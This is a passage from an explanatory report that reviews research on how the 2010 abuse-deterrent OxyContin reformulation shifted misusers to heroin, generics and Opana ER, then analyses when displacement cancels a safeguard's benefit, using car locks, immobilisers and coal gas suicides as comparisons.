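Here Y_t is the outcome in month t, such as heroin deaths per 100,000. The two curves meet at date c, where both equal γ. If the trend did not change, the αs should equal the βs and one curve should fit the whole period. The F-statistic measures the strength of the evidence against this. Evans and colleagues calculated it for every possible date and chose the date with the highest value. Testing many dates makes it more likely that an apparent break will turn up by chance, so they required an F-statistic of about 8, which is higher than the threshold for a single date.

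| Outcome | Most likely break | F-statistic | Clear break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone shipments | July–September 2010 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Oxycodone prescriptions | August 2010 | 27.9 | Yes |
| Heroin deaths | September 2010 | 99.8 | Yes |
| Medical treatment for heroin poisoning | September 2010 | 3.5 | No |
| Recreational painkiller use | April–June 2010 | 0.8 | No |

Oxycodone shipments and prescriptions stopped rising when the new pill arrived, and heroin deaths began to climb a month later. That timing is possible even though pharmacies still had old pills in stock, because the method detects a change in the direction of a trend, and the increase after September 2010 could begin gradually.

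The researchers then looked for breaks in shipments of seven other opioids. If doctors had become more cautious about opioids in general, or if a new law had restricted them, some of these shipments should have turned downwards in the same quarter. None showed a statistically significant downward break. The change in August 2010 was therefore specific to oxycodone, and the new OxyContin is the obvious candidate for the cause.

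### Whether fewer people died

The new pill could have caused a rise in heroin deaths and still saved lives, if it prevented more deaths from other opioids. To investigate this, Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups, based on whether each state was above or below the median on two measures from 2008 and 2009. The first was oxycodone shipments per person, a rough measure of how many people misused the drug. The second was the heroin death rate, a rough measure of how easy heroin was to find.

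The table shows how much the monthly trend in deaths changed after August 2010, in deaths per 100 million people. For example, in states that were high on both measures, the monthly heroin death rate had been rising by 2.5 every month before then and rose by 7.5 every month afterwards, a change of about 5.

| Oxycodone shipments | Heroin deaths before the switch | Change for heroin | Change for other opioids | Change for both combined |
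|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | +0.8 | −5.4 | −4.5 |
| High | Low | +2.4 | −9.6 | −7.5 |
| Low | High | +1.0 | −5.6 | −4.4 |
| High | High | +4.9 | −3.5 | +1.0 |

The results depend heavily on the availability of heroin. Where oxycodone was common but heroin was scarce, growth in combined deaths slowed the most. Where both were common, growth in deaths from other opioids slowed less, heroin deaths rose more, and growth in combined deaths did not slow. So the new pill may have saved lives in three of the four groups in the first two years.

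This is more favourable to the new pill than the researchers' summary that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death". That conclusion comes from a separate national test. When Evans and colleagues looked for a break in combined deaths, the most likely date was again August 2010, but the F-statistic was only 1.2, so they could not rule out that the total had continued along its old path. The test doesn't show that the two changes were exactly equal, and it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The number of "prevented" deaths also depends on assuming that deaths from other opioids would otherwise have kept rising as quickly as before.

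Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on overdose deaths either, and their evidence has a similar weakness. States with more OxyContin misuse before the 2010 switch had slightly larger increases in total overdose deaths afterward, but the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Deaths from opioids other than heroin had already been rising faster in these states before the switch, so the comparison is less reliable for total deaths than for heroin deaths. Alpert and colleagues conclude that substitution "completely unraveled the benefits", but it is safer to conclude that no benefit was detectable by 2013.

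Deaths can stay the same even if fewer people misuse opioids. Evans and colleagues think the number of people misusing them probably did fall, because far more people misuse painkillers than heroin and painkiller misuse seems to have declined. But they roughly estimate that 0.5% of heroin users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.15% of recreational painkiller users. The switch to heroin was malign displacement, and the people who switched also lost the one safety advantage of a factory-made pill, its known dose.

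### The long run

Both teams studied only the first few years and warned that the long-run effects might differ. Most of the people affected at first were already misusing OxyContin, and many were addicted, so they had a strong reason to find a substitute. The long-run effect also depends on people who hadn't yet started. If the new pill made patients and curious teenagers less likely to become addicted, fewer people would later move to heroin, and deaths might eventually fall below what they would have been with the old pill.

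Evans and colleagues did not expect this benefit to be large. A rough calculation suggested that the new pill might eventually prevent about 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year nationwide. The benefit could also take a long time to appear, because fatal heroin overdoses happen, on average, five to ten years after people start using the drug.

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, repeated the state comparison using data up to 2017. If the new pill was keeping people from starting, the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths should have weakened over time, but it grew stronger every year until 2016 and first weakened in 2017.

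Deaths from synthetic opioids followed the same pattern with a delay. The main synthetic opioid is illegally made fentanyl, which is about 50 times as strong as heroin. Until 2013, a state's earlier OxyContin misuse did not predict changes in these deaths, but from then on they rose much more steeply in states where misuse had been higher. By 2017, a state whose earlier misuse rate was 0.23 percentage points higher, a typical difference between states, had about 4.5 more synthetic opioid deaths per 100,000 people as a result.

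Powell and Pacula attribute this to the growth of the illegal market. People who had been misusing a prescription drug began to buy from heroin dealers, and the larger demand encouraged suppliers to look for cheaper ways to meet it. One was fentanyl, which was first used as a filler in bags sold as heroin. Buyers could not tell how much fentanyl they were getting, so the same habit became far more deadly.

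The harm also seems to have spread to people who used other drugs. Cocaine deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common, again after a delay. When Powell and Pacula excluded deaths that also involved synthetic opioids, most of this pattern disappeared. This suggests that either dealers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine or more people were taking both drugs. If dealers were mixing them, some of the victims may never have misused OxyContin or any other opioid.

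By 2017 the effect on total overdose deaths was no longer too small to detect. Each percentage point of earlier misuse went with 20.4 more deaths per 100,000 people, relative to 2010. The average misuse rate across the country had been about 0.57%, which gives

20.4 × 0.57 ≈ 11.6

more deaths per 100,000 in 2017 than there would have been without the change. That is more than double the rate they predict for a country with no OxyContin misuse. The same method gives an increase of only 1.7 deaths per 100,000, or 14%, for 2013. A researcher who stopped in 2013 would have concluded that the new pill mostly exchanged one cause of death for another, whereas one who continued to 2017 would have concluded that it made the epidemic much worse.

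Powell and Pacula also looked for the expected fall in new addictions, using records of people entering treatment for the first time. In states with more OxyContin misuse before the switch, first-time admissions for heroin rose faster, and first-time admissions for opioids as a whole had not fallen even seven years after it. First-time treatment is an imperfect measure of new addiction, because many people use a drug for years before seeking help.

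The 2017 estimate is much less certain than the evidence that some people moved to heroin in 2010 and 2011. It again relies on a prediction for a place with no OxyContin misuse, this time seven years ahead. The prediction is that overdose deaths would have gradually fallen after 2010, which Powell and Pacula admit may come from extrapolating too far. Other causes also had more time to affect deaths by 2017. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in deaths, which rules out some of these causes. But if fentanyl first reached the states with the most OxyContin misuse for some unrelated reason, this method would wrongly attribute the resulting deaths to the new pill.

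## Do the OxyContin findings survive re-examination?

The original studies could not easily tell which other prescription pills people took once OxyContin became hard to crush, because the shipment figures available to them combined oxycodone from every manufacturer. *The Washington Post* later won a court order and published the government's database of painkiller sales, known as ARCOS, for 2006 to 2014. It lists the manufacturer, distributor and pharmacy for every pill, so researchers could separate OxyContin from its competitors.

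### Generic oxycodone

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used these records to show that OxyContin was a smaller part of the market than most researchers had assumed. From 2006 to 2012 it made up about 3% of the oxycodone pills sold in the United States. Its share by strength was about 20%, because each pill held so much of the drug. That share had been 68% in 2002, but Purdue lost its patent in 2004 and other companies entered the market. The 20% average somewhat understates OxyContin's importance just before the reformulation, since its share in the average state was about 36% in 2009. Even so, most of the oxycodone on sale in August 2010 was easy to crush and remained so afterward.

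Someone who could no longer crush OxyContin could therefore crush a few generic pills of the same drug. To look for this, Zhang and Guth compared metropolitan areas outside Florida with high and low exposure to OxyContin before the switch. They measured sales in milligrams of morphine of equal strength. After the switch, OxyContin sales fell by 15.1 milligrams per person more in the high-exposure areas than in the others, and sales of other oxycodone rose by 10.3 milligrams more. The ratio is

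10.3 / 15.1 ≈ 0.68

so an estimated 68% of the lost sales moved to generics. A second method gave 55%. Both figures include sales to ordinary patients, so neither is the share of misusers who switched.

The researchers then compared deaths, accounting for each area's earlier exposure to both OxyContin and generics. Areas with more exposure to OxyContin had no significant extra rise in deaths from heroin or other opioids. If this is right, displacement cancelled the new pill's benefit without making matters worse, because people moved to a nearly identical drug.

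### How leaving out a drug can mislead

Zhang and Guth think the earlier studies suffered from omitted-variable bias. This occurs when a comparison leaves out a real cause, and its effect gets credited to something else that tends to occur in the same places. Suppose the growth in an area's heroin deaths, Y, follows the equation

Y = β₁ × O + β₂ × G + ε

where O is earlier exposure to OxyContin, G is earlier exposure to generic oxycodone and ε is everything else. The two βs are the true effects. A researcher who leaves out G will, on average, estimate the effect of OxyContin as

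β₁ + β₂ × d

where d is how much higher G tends to be in areas where O is one unit higher. To take invented numbers, let OxyContin have no effect (β₁ = 0), let generics have an effect of 2, and let d be 0.8. The researcher will then find an effect of 1.6 for OxyContin, all of which belongs to the generics.

When Zhang and Guth left generics out of their own data, areas with more OxyContin exposure had larger increases in heroin deaths, as in the original studies. The link disappeared once they put generics back in.

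This shows that the bias could have produced the original result, but it doesn't prove that it did. Likewise, generics predicted heroin deaths when the researchers left out OxyContin. Areas with a lot of one drug usually had a lot of the other, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the correlation between two causes is r, including both multiplies the uncertainty of each estimate by roughly 1/√(1 − r²), which is 2.3 for r = 0.9. In Zhang and Guth's main year-by-year analysis, neither drug had a statistically significant link with heroin deaths, although their conclusion describes the link for generics as significant. Only a simpler before-and-after comparison clearly pointed to generics.

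The result also depends on how misuse is measured. The national survey did not ask directly about generic oxycodone, so Zhang and Guth used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, arguing that people often called generic pills "Percs". That question covered misuse at any time in a person's life, so they used lifetime misuse for OxyContin as well, and multiplied both by local sales. When they instead used past-year misuse of OxyContin, as the original studies had, they found a positive effect on heroin deaths at the state level. They consider that comparison unfair to OxyContin's competitors because it compares a current measure with an outdated one. That is reasonable, but lifetime misuse is a poor guide to how many people needed a substitute in 2010.

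The original papers already partly answer this objection. Alpert and colleagues controlled for misuse of all prescription painkillers, and their estimate went up, though that category includes many milder drugs as well as generic oxycodone. The generic explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing, because Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths turned upwards in September 2010, a month after OxyContin changed and generic pills did not. Zhang and Guth call the cause of the rise unresolved and accept that some OxyContin users may have switched to heroin. They reject the claim that the new pill was the sole cause, but Alpert and colleagues had attributed at most 80% of the rise to it.

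### Opana ER

Opana ER, another substitute, was closer to the old OxyContin than most generics were. The company Endo sold this slow-release pill from 2006 to 2017. It contained oxymorphone, a stronger relative of oxycodone, and held up to 24 times the dose of a typical opioid pill. People could get the whole dose at once by crushing it.

*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after Purdue reformulated OxyContin. By January 2012, the increase equaled about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. Opana ER replaced OxyContin almost one for one in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but it replaced only about 3% of the lost use in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii.

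Some of the increase may have had other causes. Endo aimed its sales calls at doctors who prescribed a lot of OxyContin, and Opana ER use was already growing in high-OxyContin states before August 2010. When the researchers looked for a break in the trend, they estimated that Opana ER replaced about 28% of the lost OxyContin.

In February 2012 Endo also made Opana ER hard to crush, and its use soon fell back to the level of early 2010. To study this second reformulation, Graham and colleagues compared states that had used similar amounts of OxyContin before 2010 but different amounts of Opana ER afterwards. Until 2012, heroin deaths rose about equally in states with high and low Opana ER use. After Endo's reformulation, they rose faster in the high-use states. The researchers interpret this as a second wave of people moving to heroin, which earlier studies had attributed entirely to OxyContin.

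They then used their equation to predict what would have happened if Opana ER use had stayed at its earlier level. The heroin death rate actually rose by 343% between 2009 and 2016, and the predicted rise was 231%. The difference, as a share of the actual rise, is

(343 − 231) / 343 ≈ 33%

So closing this route at the same time as the OxyContin route might have cut the growth in heroin deaths by up to a third. By the same calculation, it might have cut the growth in deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl by up to 38%.

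These estimates depend on why deaths rose more in the states with a lot of Opana ER. Graham and colleagues suggest that Opana ER may have kept more people addicted, or made their addictions worse, until they had to find something else. In that case, closing the route early would have saved lives. But they also suggest that Opana ER may only have delayed a move to heroin that some people would have made anyway. In that case, closing it earlier would have made some of the deaths happen sooner.

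Endo's new pill was also easier to dissolve in water and inject than Purdue's, although it resisted crushing. Injecting increased, which contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana in 2015.

Graham and colleagues support the original studies' main finding. Using OxyContin shipments instead of survey answers, they found the same rise in heroin deaths, and adding Opana ER to the comparison reduced OxyContin's share of the effect by only 15–20%. But they contradict Zhang and Guth on generics, finding no shift from OxyContin to other oxycodone pills.

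Both teams used the ARCOS records, so the disagreement probably comes from their methods. Zhang and Guth compared metropolitan areas and adjusted for each area's prior exposure to generics. Graham and colleagues compared whole states, sorted by their earlier use of OxyContin. The estimate that generics replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin applies only to areas with high exposure to generics, while the estimate that Opana ER replaced 41% applies to the whole country. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two figures and conclude that the drugs together more than replaced the lost OxyContin.

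### The date of the change in West Virginia

If a general shortage of prescription opioids pushed people towards heroin, the date of the OxyContin switch should matter less than the date when total supply began to fall. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tested this in West Virginia, where most of the pills shipped were generic oxycodone or another painkiller, hydrocodone. They looked at what share of 9,419 opioid deaths there from 2005 to 2020 involved heroin or illegally made synthetic opioids.

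The researchers fitted a line that could start to climb at one of several dates, and allowed six months for a change in supply to affect deaths. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower, and so better, for closer fits and simpler models. They treated a difference of two or more as meaningful.

| Possible cause | Date | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| New OxyContin | July–September 2010 | −185.6 |
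| Peak in total shipments, by number of pills | July–September 2011 | −189.4 |
| Peak in total shipments, by strength | October–December 2012 | −180.7 |

The peak in the number of pills fits best, which supports the idea that falling total supply mattered more than the new OxyContin. But the peak by strength fits worse than the new OxyContin does, and strength is arguably the better measure of how much opioid was available to misusers. The result also depends on a single state, West Virginia, which was unusual because Opana ER replaced OxyContin there almost one for one. That could have delayed the move to heroin by about a year even if the new OxyContin caused it.

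The outcome is also a share of deaths, which can rise because heroin deaths go up or because prescription opioid deaths go down. It is a good measure of when one kind of death replaced another, but it can't show whether total deaths would have been lower with the old pill.

### Asking people whether they used heroin

All of these studies compare places, and none follows individual people from OxyContin to heroin. A state could have had a lot of OxyContin misuse and a large rise in heroin deaths without the same people being involved in both.

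*The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) therefore used individual answers to the national survey from 2005 to 2014. The sample was 81,400 adults who had misused painkillers by 2010. About 17,000 of them had misused OxyContin, and the rest had misused only other painkillers. If the new pill led people to use heroin, heroin use should have grown more in the OxyContin group.

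They found no sign of this. The odds of starting heroin among OxyContin misusers, relative to other misusers, fell by 58% after the switch. OxyContin misusers were still far more likely than other misusers to start heroin, and about 1.7% of them had started in the past year, both before and after the switch. The relative odds fell because the share among other misusers rose from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

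For heroin use in general, Wolff and colleagues found no significant relative change. Their best estimate was an increase of 1% in the relative odds, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 30% to a rise of 48%. The percentages behind this estimate are less reassuring than the ratio:

| Used heroin in the past year | Before the switch | After the switch | Additional users per 1,000 |
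|---|---|---|---|
| Had misused OxyContin | 5.6% | 7.4% | 18 |
| Had misused only other painkillers | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2 |

Heroin use grew by roughly a third in both groups, allowing for rounding, so the ratio between them hardly changed. But deaths depend on the number of users, and the OxyContin group gained nine times as many new heroin users per thousand people. The survey is therefore compatible with a substantial rise in heroin deaths among people who had misused OxyContin. It doesn't prove that the new pill was responsible, because cheaper heroin could have raised use by a similar proportion in both groups.

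The survey also leaves out homeless people and people in institutions, and it relies on respondents to admit to using heroin. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that both may lead to underestimates. Their OxyContin group includes anyone who had ever misused the drug by 2010, even if only once and long before, which means many people in the group were not regularly misusing it when the new pill was introduced. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for the FDA, which had approved the pill.

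Wolff and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the new pill did good. Misuse of any prescription painkiller fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had misused OxyContin, whose relative odds of misuse dropped by 21%. Some of them apparently stopped misusing painkillers instead of switching to another brand.

### A change in who supplied the heroin

The heroin itself changed during these years. Donahoe and Soliman (2025), in *What fueled the illicit opioid epidemic?*, report that Mexican trafficking organisations began taking over white powder heroin production from Colombian ones in 2012. The Mexican heroin varied more in strength, and suppliers mixed fentanyl into it. Other parts of the country used black tar heroin, which did not change in this way. By comparing the two kinds of market, Donahoe and Soliman estimate that the takeover increased heroin death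 rates by about 230% and fentanyl death rates by about 890% between 2012 and 2019. They conclude that earlier changes to the legal market, including the new OxyContin, cannot explain these effects.

This seriously challenges Powell and Pacula's estimate for 2017, because a change of supplier could have brought fentanyl to the states with the most OxyContin misuse for reasons unrelated to the pill. The takeover also began the year Endo changed Opana ER, so it may explain some of the second wave that Graham and colleagues found.

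The takeover can't explain the first wave, because heroin deaths had already begun to rise in 2010. It also doesn't fit Alpert and colleagues' similar, though less certain, estimate for the western states, where heroin was usually black tar.

Both explanations can be true at once, and then neither has a fixed share of the blame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people use heroin and 0.5% of them die each year, which makes 500 deaths. If a new pill leads another 50,000 people to use heroin, deaths rise by 250, to 750. If the heroin supply instead becomes three times as dangerous, deaths rise by 1,000, to 1,500. If both happen, deaths rise by 1,750, to 2,250, which is 500 more than the two separate increases combined. Those 500 deaths need both causes, so a study of the pill and a study of the supply could each correctly count them.

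### What the FDA's advisers concluded

When the FDA approved the new OxyContin, it required Purdue to study how the change affected actual misuse. Purdue submitted four studies, and the FDA asked its outside advisers to judge them in September 2020. According to the agenda, FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020), the advisers had to consider whether the evidence showed a meaningful reduction in abuse, misuse and overdose, and how the change had affected public health more widely.

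The medical news site MDedge summarised the four studies:

- Among 66,897 assessments of people with drug problems, reports of snorting or injecting OxyContin fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids.
- In 308,465 calls to poison centres, those about intentional use of OxyContin fell by up to 28%. FDA staff could not tell whether the new pill or other trends had caused this.
- Among 63,528 people entering treatment, OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27% relative to other opioids, but FDA staff considered the results mixed.
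- Insurance records of more than 950,000 patients gave no evidence that the new pill affected the rate of overdoses.

The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new pill had reduced snorting and injecting. Most of those in favour relied on the first study, and few of them rated the evidence as better than moderate. Only two advisers thought the pill had reduced abuse of OxyContin overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses.

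The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (2021), in *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval*, cites the FDA's final minutes, which record a vote of 26 to 2 against the claims about overall abuse and overdose. MDedge's count is the same for abuse and differs by one vote for overdose. Public Citizen, the campaign group that publishes the newsletter, had testified against Purdue's case at the meeting.

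The FDA's staff had already reached similar conclusions. They called the evidence on snorting and injecting "fairly compelling", mainly for people with advanced addictions, but said it was unclear whether the change had "a net public health benefit". Citing the staff summary, Edney (2020) reported in *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* that abuse by swallowing had increased slightly. This displacement to another way of taking the same drug helps explain how snorting and injecting could fall without a clear fall in overall abuse.

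The new pill may also have given doctors false confidence. The FDA's briefing papers included a survey of 320 opioid prescribers. Nearly half wrongly believed research had shown that abuse-deterrent pills reduced abuse by swallowing or were less addictive. Only a third knew that the pills were just as addictive as other opioids.

### Where the dispute stands

The dispute is still open. Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, describe the evidence on abuse-deterrent pills as mixed and conflicting. They studied the debate in Canada, where Purdue replaced OxyContin with an abuse-deterrent pill in 2012, but other companies soon sold crushable generics. In 2015 the government proposed requiring the generics to be abuse-deterrent too, which would have removed the most obvious legal alternative to the new pill. It abandoned the plan in 2016, and a bill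 with the same aim failed in Parliament.

Researchers continue to use the original method. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, compared states by their earlier OxyContin misuse and found larger increases in drug arrests and car thefts where misuse had been higher. If this is correct, the harm from displacement extended beyond drug users. But Zhao and Sun did not control for earlier misuse of generic oxycodone, so Zhang and Guth's objection applies to this study too.

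The best-supported finding is that misuse of OxyContin fell, especially by snorting and injecting. Surveys, treatment records and sales data are mostly consistent with this, although Wolff and colleagues note one study that found no significant difference in the overall rate of OxyContin misuse between 2006–2009 and 2013.

There is also good evidence that many users moved to other opioids. People in treatment reported doing so, and sales of Opana ER rose as OxyContin sales fell. It is much less certain how many went to each of heroin, Opana ER and generic oxycodone. This matters because a person who moved to generics could be in about the same danger as before, while heroin was considerably more likely to kill.

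Researchers still disagree about the new pill's effect on total deaths. Powell and Pacula estimate a large increase by 2017, Zhang and Guth find no effect up to 2014, and Donahoe and Soliman attribute most of the later deaths to a change in the heroin supply. Nobody has shown that the new pill clearly reduced overdose deaths nationally.

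## When does displacement cancel the benefit of a safeguard?

Much of the OxyContin dispute is about how many people stopped misusing opioids, how many switched to another drug, and how dangerous that drug was. The same three factors largely determine whether any safeguard lowers total harm.

### Counting the harm

Suppose N people misuse a product and each does an average harm of h_A a year. After its maker adds a safeguard, a share s of them switches to a substitute, where the average harm is h_B, and a share q stops altogether. The rest carry on as before. Each person who switches adds h_B and removes h_A, and each person who stops removes h_A, so total harm changes by

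N × [s × (h_B − h_A) − q × h_A]

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

h_B / h_A = 1 + q / s

If the substitute is more harmful than that, relative to the original product, the safeguard does more harm than good.

Suppose 100 misusers each do one unit of harm, and after the safeguard is introduced, 40 carry on, 50 switch and 10 stop. The break-even ratio is then 1 + 10/50 = 1.2.

| Harm per person at the substitute | From the 40 who carry on | From the 50 who switch | Total | Change |
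|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 70 | −30% |
| 1.2 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 40 | 75 | 115 | +15% |

Harm can fall even when nobody stops. If the last ten people had also switched to a substitute that does 0.6 units of harm, total harm would be 40 + 36 = 76, still a fall of 24%.

Above the break-even point, a more effective safeguard increases total harm by more. Suppose the substitute does 1.5 units of harm, but a weak safeguard leads only ten people to switch and two to stop. Total harm then rises by 3%, compared with 15% for the safeguard that moved 60 people.

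The formula also assumes that all misusers do equal harm at the start, which probably overstates the safeguard's benefit. Casual misusers are the most likely to stop, and they may have been doing little harm. If the ten who stop had each been doing only 0.2 units of harm, and those who switch one unit each, the break-even ratio would fall from 1.2 to 1.04.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a fixed group of people, but new misusers keep arriving. A safeguard may keep some of them from ever starting, which was the main long-run hope for reformulated OxyContin. But a growing market for the substitute can also attract people who would never have misused the original product.

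A growing market can also become more dangerous for the people already in it, as Powell and Pacula believe happened with heroin and fentanyl. Suppose that in the favourable case above, 200 people were already using the substitute, at 0.6 units of harm each. The 50 newcomers attract new suppliers, and the harm rises to 0.75 units per user. The original 100 people now do 40 + 37.5 = 77.5 units of harm, a fall of 22.5. But the 200 existing users do 30 units more, so total harm rises by 7.5, even though a researcher who followed only the original group would conclude that the safeguard had worked.

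Finally, people who never misused the product may have to pay more for it or put up with a worse version. A full account has to subtract those losses from whatever harm the safeguard prevents.

### Locks on every car, or only on new ones

Car theft is a useful comparison because West Germany and Britain introduced much the same steering column lock in different ways. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) tracks the results over decades.

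West Germany required the locks on new cars, and on all new motorcycles and mopeds except the slowest, from July 1961. Those already on the road had to have them by the end of June 1962. Thieves took 20% fewer motor vehicles in 1963 than in 1960. Earlier research put the fall at 63% for cars alone, but Webb explains that this was a mistake, because the police statistics included motorcycles before 1963 and excluded them afterwards. The immediate effect on cars alone is unknown.

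In Britain, manufacturers voluntarily agreed to fit the locks, but only to new cars. The risk of theft fell sharply for those cars but nearly doubled for older ones, and total vehicle thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. The number of vehicles was growing by only about 2.5% a year, so thefts per vehicle also rose. But nobody knows how much theft would have risen without the locks, so the figures don't prove that displacement was complete.

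Only 37% of cars in London had the locks by 1973, and researchers at the time expected more benefit as old cars were scrapped. Thefts of vehicles levelled off in the 1980s, rising only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. Webb credits the locks with part of the levelling off. The evidence is weaker than for the early years, because victims were also reporting more thefts from vehicles, and more cars contained radios worth stealing. Owners also recovered a shrinking share of stolen cars, which suggests that the locks had deterred joyriders more than professionals.

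Even West Germany's coverage had a gap, because mopeds that could not reach 25 kilometres an hour were exempt, and on any two-wheeler a thief could force the lock with the handlebars or wheel the machine away. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70% of vehicle thefts. But when the helmet law made those harder to steal, thieves did not return to cars in large numbers. One explanation Webb considers is that protecting all cars within a year had destroyed a culture of car theft among young people. Young people in Britain still had plenty of old cars to practise on.

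### The Dutch immobiliser

An immobiliser is an electronic device that prevents a thief from starting a car by joining the ignition wires. The European Union required it in all new cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008 to estimate both its protection and its displacement. In simplified form, they fitted

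ln(y) = β × I + δ × O + controls

y is the theft rate for cars of a given model and age in a given year, and I is the share of those cars with an immobiliser as standard. O is 1 for cars without an immobiliser after protected versions of the same model went on sale, and 0 otherwise. The regression controls for the model, the car's age, its year of manufacture and the calendar year. The estimates were −0.46 for β and 0.26 for δ.

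Without the displacement term, the estimate for protected cars was −0.72. Van Ours and Vollaard read this as a 72% reduction, subtracted 26% for displacement and arrived at a net reduction of 46%. But logarithmic changes this large are not percentages. To convert them, one has to calculate

e^−0.46 ≈ 0.63 and e^0.26 ≈ 1.30

So thefts of protected cars fell by about 37% compared with a world without immobilisers, and thefts of unprotected cars rose by about 30%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%, which is close to the converted figure.

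The 37% applies when every car has the device. If only half do, and thieves were equally interested in both halves to begin with, the theft rate relative to its old level is

0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1.30 ≈ 0.96

which is a fall of just 4%. With 90% coverage, roughly what the Netherlands had reached by 2010, the same sum gives a fall of 30%. This is only a rough guide, because the amount of displacement must itself change with coverage, and the 30% estimate is imprecise. But it shows how the same device can look nearly useless early on and very effective later.

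The immobiliser worked best against casual thieves. It cut thefts by about half for the two cheapest classes of car, which joyriders tend to take. For executive cars the estimated reduction was about 15%, too uncertain to rule out no effect. Some professional thieves stole the keys or hauled cars away on a truck, and after about ten years thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics. Van Ours and Vollaard saw no sign that thieves switched to motorcycles, whose theft rate fell throughout the period, but they did not investigate other crimes further.

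Drivers paid for the device. The published version estimates that manufacturers had to fit it to 34 cars, at €50 each, to prevent one theft. The total of €1,700 is well below the social cost of a stolen vehicle, which the working paper's sources put at €5,000 or more.

### Removing poisonous gas

Suicide is a hard test for any safeguard because a strongly motivated person might be expected to find a substitute. Between 1963 and 1975, British gas suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from domestic gas. Clarke and Mayhew's *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over that period, while they rose in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

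These figures put a rough limit on displacement. About 2,300 people killed themselves with domestic gas in 1963, and about 3,400 by other means. By 1975, suicides by other means had risen to nearly 3,700. Even if all of that increase was substitution, it would offset only about an eighth of the reduction in gas suicides. Substitution could have been greater if suicides by other means would otherwise have fallen.

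National totals also hide differences between groups. *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age group and in both sexes, but suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. A later re-analysis, *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, found that increased use of another method partly offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men, but that there was very little substitution among older men.

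The reduction in suicides also seemed smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew attribute this to a simultaneous but unrelated rise in suicides by other methods. They may be right, but displacement would also cause such a rise, so these two cases are weaker evidence than England and Wales.

The gas change nevertheless shows that people with a serious intention do not always look for a substitute. Clarke and Mayhew argue that people act when their restraints are weak and a method they find acceptable is available. The gas change also covered everyone connected to the supply, whereas a British car thief in 1973 could still find an unprotected car on most streets.

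### How often researchers find displacement

Guerette and Bowers's review covers a much wider range of safeguards. They examined 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, many of which had looked for displacement in more than one way. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results:

| What might change | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion of benefits observed |
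|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 23% figure is the share of examinations in which researchers saw signs that crime had moved, whatever the amount, not the share of crimes that moved. The reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises using the numbers only as a general guide. Better evidence on the amount comes from a subset of 13 projects with enough data to compare gains and losses. When crime moved to another place in these projects, the amount that moved was usually smaller than the reduction.

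The table is also least informative about changes of method, target and time, because nearly half of the examinations concerned place. Some displacement does not appear in the data. For example, an offender who moves from burglary to internet fraud may disappear from the local statistics without doing any less harm.

According to the Center, displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how close those alternatives are. People with addictions and career criminals are the most likely to switch. Opportunists often give up because learning a new method takes effort. For example, after police and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had little commitment to the trade and left it when it became harder and riskier.

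Diffusion of benefits, in which unprotected targets also become safer, often happens because offenders overestimate how far a safeguard extends. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, a prevention project gave some houses extra protection, and burglaries fell across the whole estate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests that offenders in such cases know about the new measures but are unsure which targets have them. Researchers who treated the unprotected houses as an unaffected comparison group would miss this benefit, which should be added to the accounting above.

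### Protection that thieves can see

If uncertainty can protect the neighbours, it matters whether offenders can tell which targets have a safeguard. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied this in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), using Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. After a theft, the police switch it on and follow the signal. Nothing outside the car shows that it has one, so buying Lojack does not make that car less likely to be stolen.

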